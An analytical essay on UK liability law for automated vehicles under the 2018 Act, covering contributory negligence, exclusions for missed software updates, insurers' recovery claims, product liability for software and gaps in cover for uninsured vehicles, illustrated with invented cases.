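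The first claimants will bear much of the cost of resolving these questions. Bevan pointed out that nobody could tell whether the system would be held to the standard of a reasonably careful driver, a highly skilled driver, reasonably proficient software or perfection. He did not want to leave the answer to the courts, because injured people might face potentially ruinous appeals. In the cyclist's case, the choice of standard changes the damages by £30,000, but an appeal could cost more than that, so a cautious claimant would settle for an amount between the two possible awards.

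Cycling UK's evidence suggests that this already happens with ordinary cars. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), an analysis of responses to their last consultation, reports the charity's claim that insurers routinely blame injured cyclists for not wearing a helmet or high-visibility clothing, without showing that either would have made a difference. Cycling UK said these arguments never succeed when cyclists contest them, which seems too sweeping. It also suspected that the arguments routinely reduce settlements, because solicitors warn their clients about the risk of losing. If that is right, claimants may accept lower settlements while they wait for the courts to clarify the law, a problem Glassbrook's argument does not deal with. Claims that settle also produce no case law to end the uncertainty.

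A fixed standard is still unattractive, because a poor rule in the statute would affect every claimant until Parliament changed it, while a poor county court decision affects only one. Glassbrook's case for waiting is therefore persuasive about the standard. It is much less persuasive about the drafting, because Parliament could have written section 3(1) more simply without knowing how lidar would perform. A clearer section would have spared the first claimants an argument about its meaning and still left the court free to choose the comparison.

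### From the 2021 consultation to the 2022 report

After the first consultation, the Law Commissions concluded that the 2018 Act might be "good enough for now". Their third consultation, open from December 2020 to March 2021, asked whether the Act's treatment of contributory negligence and causation was adequate at this stage, with a government review to follow based on practical experience. Of the 58 who answered, 38 agreed, five disagreed and 15 gave other responses.

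These figures look far more favourable than those from 2019, but the question had changed. Someone could find section 3 obscure and still be content to leave it unchanged until some claims had been made.

The Bar Council took roughly that position in March 2021, in the response that Glassbrook helped to write. It agreed that the Act was adequate for the time being, but found the wording of section 3(1) "not straightforward" and complex enough that it might need review. It offered a possible reading, under which the court treats the automated system as human when comparing fault. The Law Commissions had worried about that reading in the case of the unlit cyclist. Allen & Overy's test could reconcile the reading with their concern, since its imagined driver is human but has the information the vehicle had.

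The Scottish judges repeated their call for a simpler provision. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders now asked the future safety regulator to issue guidance as real cases arose and update it regularly. This request is closer to Glassbrook's approach than the Society's earlier proposal was, because the guidance would be based on the facts of real cases. The guidance would help the second group of claimants more than the first. The academics James Marson and Katy Ferris asked for section 3(2) to be reconsidered, objecting that it lets insurers partially escape liability.

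Stewarts Law was the most critical of waiting, predicting that many victims would face "lengthy and costly legal battles" while insurers sought rulings from the courts. In their July 2021 summary, the Law Commissions acknowledged the concern that unclear law would favour insurers because of the "inequality of arms" between them and victims, and promised to consider the calls for guidance.

The fuller analysis appeared in January 2022 with the Law Commissions' final report. According to the analysis, most respondents wanted to postpone any review until they could see how the Act worked in practice. The Law Commissions cautioned that the analysis did not represent their decided views. The two-thirds majority therefore shows what respondents were prepared to accept, but does not settle what section 3 means.

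The promised review may not deal with section 3's rules on contributory negligence at all. The Bar Council noted that the 2018 Act provides "to that extent" for its own review, through the ministerial report that section 7 requires. But that report has to cover only the effect of section 1 and whether vehicles have appropriate insurance or other arrangements.

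## Software exclusions, insurers' recovery claims and claims outside the Act

Section 2(6) of the 2018 Act prevents an insurer from using policy terms to avoid its liability under section 2, with one exception. Under section 4, a policy may exclude or limit what the insurer owes to an insured person if the accident resulted directly from prohibited changes to the vehicle's software or a missing safety-critical update. If the policy has no such term, the insurer pays in the usual way.

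Section 4(1)(a) applies to alterations that the policy prohibits and that the insured person made or knew about. Section 4(1)(b) applies to a failure to install safety-critical updates that the insured person knows, "or ought reasonably to know", are safety-critical.

An insured person is anyone the policy covers to use the vehicle, which can include a spouse, an employee or a hire customer who has never seen the policy. Section 4(2) therefore protects insured people other than the policyholder. They lose cover for a software alteration only if they knew at the time of the accident that the policy prohibited it. A policyholder who knew about the alteration cannot avoid the exclusion by saying they had not read the policy.

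Section 4(2) does not extend to updates. Someone who borrows a car can lose cover because of a missing update that they should have recognised as safety-critical, and the wording does not require that they were the one who failed to install it. The definition of "insured person" depends on the policy, so a named driver still meets it if the car hits them while they are crossing the road. Section 4 could therefore remove their claim too.

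Software exclusions do not limit the rights of third parties. Some respondents to the Law Commissions' third consultation feared that a missed update would leave victims as if the car were uninsured. The Law Commissions replied that the insurer must still pay third parties, though the policy may allow it to recover the money from the insured person. Sections 4(3) to 4(5) provide for that recovery and give people who do not hold the policy the same protection over alterations.

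Glassbrook does not appear to give a view of section 4 in any of his freely available comments. The passages that the Law Commissions quoted from his 2019 paper concern other parts of the Act. The 2019 book has a chapter called "Exclusions and restrictions in the AEVA 2018", but the free opening chapter only refers readers to that chapter for the reasons some claims may fall outside the Act. The Bar Council response that he helped write in 2021 described updating safety-critical software as a new responsibility for private owners and suggested that driver education should cover it.

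### An invented example: the ignored update

Anna owns a listed automated vehicle and holds the policy on it. The manufacturer messages her that the car may be slow to recognise pedestrians at dusk, and that she should not let it drive itself until she installs an update. She keeps dismissing the message for three weeks. One evening the car, while driving itself, brakes too late, hits a pedestrian called Ben and runs into a wall. Ben's damages are £80,000 and Anna's are £30,000. The updated software would have stopped the car in time.

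Ben receives £80,000 from the insurer whatever Anna's policy says. Her own position depends on its terms.

| Terms of Anna's policy | Ben receives | Anna receives | Anna repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion and full recovery | £80,000 | Nothing | £80,000 |
| Full exclusion, recovery limited to £10,000 | £80,000 | Nothing | £10,000 |
| No exclusion and no recovery term | £80,000 | Up to £30,000 | Nothing |

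In the last case Anna might receive less than £30,000, because a court could reduce her damages under section 3(1) for her carelessness. Section 3(2) would probably not bar her claim, because the slow software was presumably a cause too.

Anna's position differs by as much as £110,000 between the best and worst policies. The law firm Hogan Lovells called the power to exclude liability a potential "bright spot" for insurers in *The road ahead*. The right to recover Ben's £80,000 may be worth less than it seems, because few private owners could pay that much. NFU Mutual told the Law Commissions that it would be difficult to recover money from individuals who missed updates or tampered with their vehicles.

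### Testing the terms of section 4

Anna's case is easy because the manufacturer told her exactly what was wrong. Most update messages are vaguer.

Under section 4(6), an update is safety-critical if it would be "unsafe to use the vehicle" without it. In *Self-driving cars and safety-critical software updates*, written about the Bill, the law firm Mills & Reeve called this definition circular and turned to road traffic legislation, which treats a vehicle as dangerous if using it involves a danger of injury to any person. That test would exclude an update that only prevents scraped bumpers, but it does not settle how much danger makes a vehicle unsafe. For example, if an update halves a tiny risk of collision, the older software may still be safer than most human drivers, and ministers will have listed the car on the basis that it could drive itself safely.

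The phrase "use the vehicle" causes a further difficulty. Anna's car was safe when she drove it herself, and only its automated mode needed the update. Read literally, the definition might not cover such an update. A court would probably ask whether it was unsafe to use the vehicle in the way that led to the accident, because otherwise section 4(1)(b) would exclude many of the updates it seems designed to cover.

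The words "ought reasonably to know" in section 4 go further than the government's explanation of them. According to Parallel Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill Debate* (2018), the House of Lords heard that clause 4 was for the few cases in which an owner has to act and "knowingly chooses not to install" a safety-critical update. But the section also covers an owner who never realised that the update mattered. The manufacturer's description of the update will therefore be important, because an owner who ignores "general improvements" has a much better excuse than one who ignores a warning about pedestrians. BMW suggested to the Law Commissions that manufacturers could help courts by explaining how owners should install updates and what warnings the vehicle had given.

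Section 4 does not specify how quickly an owner must act. The Freight Transport Association asked what a reasonable time would be, and suggested that it might depend on how serious the danger was. That seems right, but the owner would then have to judge the danger from a message on a screen.

"Direct result" should be narrower than "partly caused by", the phrase that brings an accident within section 2, but it does not require the missed update to be the only cause. The insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, so it would need to show what the updated software would have done. Suppose the update would have slowed Anna's car from 30 miles an hour to 15 before it hit Ben. The accident would still have happened, although the injuries would have been milder. Section 3(1) covers a claimant who contributed to the accident "or the damage resulting from it", but section 4 refers only to the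 accident, so Anna could reasonably argue that the exclusion does not apply.

### Who is responsible for updates?

The transport minister Baroness Sugg expected the "overwhelming majority" of software updates to install over the air without any action by the owner, according to a letter reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons. If she was right, section 4(1)(b) will matter mainly when automatic installation fails or the owner has to approve it.

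A car that spends a fortnight in an underground garage may miss a software update because it has no signal. In the Law Commissions' 2019 analysis, the insurer Zurich raised failures caused by poor connectivity, and Aviva asked how software is updated and by whom. The British Vehicle Rental and Leasing Association pointed out that the registered keeper of a hire car is often not the person using it. The hire company may receive the warning while the customer needs the cover. The exclusion should not normally affect the customer, who would have no reason to know about the update unless the car also displayed the warning on its screen.

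The law firm Kennedys proposed requiring manufacturers to design automated vehicles that cannot start a journey without the latest safety-critical software. It compared this to cars that will not set off until the driver fastens a seat belt, and said that it made "no practical real-world sense" to put the responsibility on the owner or user. This is a better solution than section 4(1)(b), because it prevents the accident instead of deciding who loses money afterwards. The car could disable only its automated mode, so people who can drive would not be stranded. A car without manual controls could not move, which is inconvenient but preferable to letting it drive unsafely.

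### Recovery claims under section 5

Section 5 gives the insurer a wider right of recovery. Once a court judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has settled the amount that the insurer owes the victim, anyone else who is liable to the victim for the accident is "under the same liability" to the insurer.

The insurer therefore takes over the victim's legal position, including its weaknesses. In Glassbrook's example of the parked car, the insurer can recover from the erratic cyclist only by proving negligence, as the parked car's owner would have had to. If nobody was negligent and the vehicle had no defect, the insurer has nobody to recover from.

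Two rules stop anyone from profiting from the insurer's recovery claim. The insurer and the victim cannot together recover more from another person than that person owed the victim. If the insurer recovers more than it paid, it must give the victim the difference. For example, an insurer that settles a claim for £60,000 and then recovers £75,000 from a manufacturer owes the victim £15,000, ignoring interest.

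Section 5 is less clear when several people share the blame. Hogan Lovells described insurers as recovering the other parties' "share of the loss", but the section does not mention shares. Another driver who was 20% to blame for a collision is ordinarily liable to the victim for all the damage, and so might be liable to the insurer for all of it too. Section 6(5) bars an insurer with a claim under section 5, but not the other driver, from using the ordinary legislation on contribution between wrongdoers. A court would therefore probably let that driver recover most of the money from the insurer.

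Section 5 is also unlikely to help an insurer recover money from its own policyholder. Anna may have been negligent towards Ben, but her policy normally covers her liability to people like him, so the insurer would have to pay back whatever it recovered from her. This is why the separate right in section 4(4) matters.

Keoghs' *Driverless Vehicles and Product Liability* explains that the insurer has two years from the settlement to bring its claim. A slow injury claim therefore does not use up this time. But if a claim settles three years after the accident, the recovery period runs until the fifth anniversary, and the evidence may be gone by then because companies might have to keep vehicle data for only 39 months. Zurich foresaw this in 2019 and argued that the duty to keep data should continue after the victim's claim had settled.

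Cost is the other obstacle. NFU Mutual said that manufacturers had "war-chests" to defend claims that might damage their brands, and could prolong a case because the victim had already received compensation. Smaller insurers might find it uneconomic to pay experts to analyse vehicle data when the claim is small. If they give up such claims, motorists will pay for defective vehicles through their premiums, and manufacturers will have less financial reason to correct the defects.

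### Why negligence disputes survive

Glassbrook and colleagues gave three reasons in 2019 why arguments about negligence would continue after the Act. First, victims may still sue other people in negligence, though the authors thought this unlikely. Second, insurers trying to recover their money from a user or another driver face the same problems of fact and law that the victim has avoided. Third, some claims fall outside the Act.

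Their example of a lane change shows how difficult those problems can be. A car is driving itself at 50 miles an hour in the middle lane and starts to move left for the next exit. A small red car is slightly ahead in the left-hand lane. The person in the driving seat feels the manoeuvre is a little early but assumes the sensors have measured the gap. The gap closes, the person reaches for the controls too late, and the cars collide.

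In the second version, the person takes over as soon as the car begins to drift and steers back into the middle lane. A blue car behind has already accelerated into the space and runs into the back of them. The person might face criticism for trusting the car in the first version and for not trusting it in the second.

The authors expected courts to consider whether the car gave a warning, how quickly the person could react, how easy the override was to use and how closely they were concentrating. Fog might be a reason not to intervene, because the sensors could detect more than the person could see. The claimant would also have to prove that an earlier intervention would have made a difference, which requires evidence about reaction times and how long the car model involved takes to switch to manual control.

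The example assumes a car outside the Act whose user must monitor the road. If the car were on the list, the red car's driver in the first version could claim from the automated vehicle's insurer without proving that anyone was careless. The insurer would struggle to recover the money from the person in the driving seat, because it is hard to call someone negligent for not correcting a car they did not need to monitor, and would do better to claim against the manufacturer.

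The second version is still difficult even for a listed car, because a human was steering at the moment of impact. The blue car's driver could argue that the automated drift to the left was part of the cause. If that argument fails, the claim is an ordinary negligence claim, and the blue car's driver may be partly or mainly to blame for accelerating too soon. The authors' second reason is therefore strongest where control has just passed between the car and a human, and weaker where the car drove itself throughout.

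The third reason is probably the most important for injured people. It applies to Anna as well as to everyone hurt by a car that is not on the list. If her policy excludes her claim, she can still sue the manufacturer for selling a car that was slow to recognise pedestrians. The manufacturer would reply that it had offered her a remedy three weeks earlier.

### Is software a product?

Anna's claim against the manufacturer, and an insurer's recovery claim after a software failure, would usually rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987 (the 1987 Act), which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. Parliament passed the 1987 Act with physical goods in mind.

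The Bar Council thought it highly likely that software already installed when the car was sold would count as part of a product. It called over-the-air updates a "grey area". BTO Solicitors identified a related defence, that the defect did not exist when the producer supplied the product. If a car is safe when sold and the manufacturer's own update later makes it dangerous, the manufacturer may still be able to use that defence. Anna's case is simpler because the fault was in the original software.

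The 1987 Act has other limits that matter more to insurers than to injured people. It does not cover damage to the defective car itself or to business property, so an insurer that has paid for a wrecked shop front must prove negligence to recover the money. Liability also ends ten years after the product was supplied, but the average British car scrapped in 2015 was 13.9 years old. If a car sold in 2028 injures someone in 2036 and the claim settles in 2039, section 5 appears to give the insurer until 2041 to bring its recovery claim. But the manufacturer's liability to the victim under the 1987 Act would have ended in 2038, and it is doubtful whether section 5 could revive it.

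Proving a defect may be harder still. Allen & Overy pointed out that a vehicle is not necessarily defective because it made the wrong decision in the case before the court, when the same decision might be right in the other 99% of cases. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scotland's barristers, thought it impossible to determine how a neural network had reached a decision, and proposed a presumption that the automated system caused any accident that happened while it was in control. Several insurers wanted to reverse the burden of proof altogether, which would greatly help their recovery claims.

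In 2019, 53 of the 87 respondents on this question wanted a review of how the 1987 Act applies to software in automated vehicles. The Law Commissions preferred a review of product liability as a whole, and 42 of 60 respondents agreed in the third consultation. Others feared a long delay, with some reason, since the Law Commission did not begin its review until 31 July 2025, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) states that a good regime should, among other aims, enable insurers to price the risks of new technology adequately.

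The review is now in formal consultation until 14 January 2027. The Law Commission's *Product liability* page sets out a provisional proposal to define "product" to include software and AI systems, even when the supplier delivers them digitally. This would remove the uncertainty over updates, but it would not by itself change the ten-year limit, the exclusion of business property or the rule about when the defect must exist. Any reform will need legislation.

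Section 41 of the 1987 Act may open a different route sooner. It lets people sue for harm caused by a breach of product safety regulations, a right that BTO Solicitors described as "often ignored". The government is consulting separately on those regulations. Sheridan (2026) suggested in *Tightening the Net* that separating them from EU law may create a new strict liability claim under section 41 for people harmed by unsafe products. The plans for products that use AI are still very general, so insurers cannot yet rely on such a claim.

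### Uninsured automated vehicles

If a private owner lets the policy lapse, the victim has no claim under section 2. The Motor Insurers' Bureau works under agreements with the government, but these are based on the assumption that there was a driver. During the Law Commissions' third consultation, which closed in March 2021, the Bureau confirmed that it had no agreement covering automated vehicles.

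Of the 73 respondents on this point, 65 agreed that the government should put measures in place to compensate these victims, and nobody disagreed. The Faculty of Advocates saw an "innate unfairness" in leaving them worse off than people hit by uninsured human drivers. Respondents disagreed more about the funding. Several insurers wanted the companies behind automated driving systems to contribute, while the Bureau asked for a debate.

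Inadequate or invalid cover may be a more common problem than a complete lack of insurance. Kennedys described a car whose automated mode is switched off when the owner buys the policy and activated later, perhaps without the right cover. AXA was concerned that owners might modify the vehicle without telling the insurer, which might give the insurer grounds to cancel the policy from the start. Section 4 protects third parties when a policy excludes the owner's own claim, but only if the policy is valid.

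DAC Beachcroft proposed that a car should not drive itself without proof of insurance. A connected car could check a database at the start of each journey. Like Kennedys' proposal on updates, this would deal with the problem before anyone was hurt. It would not help if the policy appeared valid and the insurer later cancelled it, so victims would still need a fund of last resort. Without one, someone injured by an uninsured automated vehicle may have to bring a product liability claim against its manufacturer.
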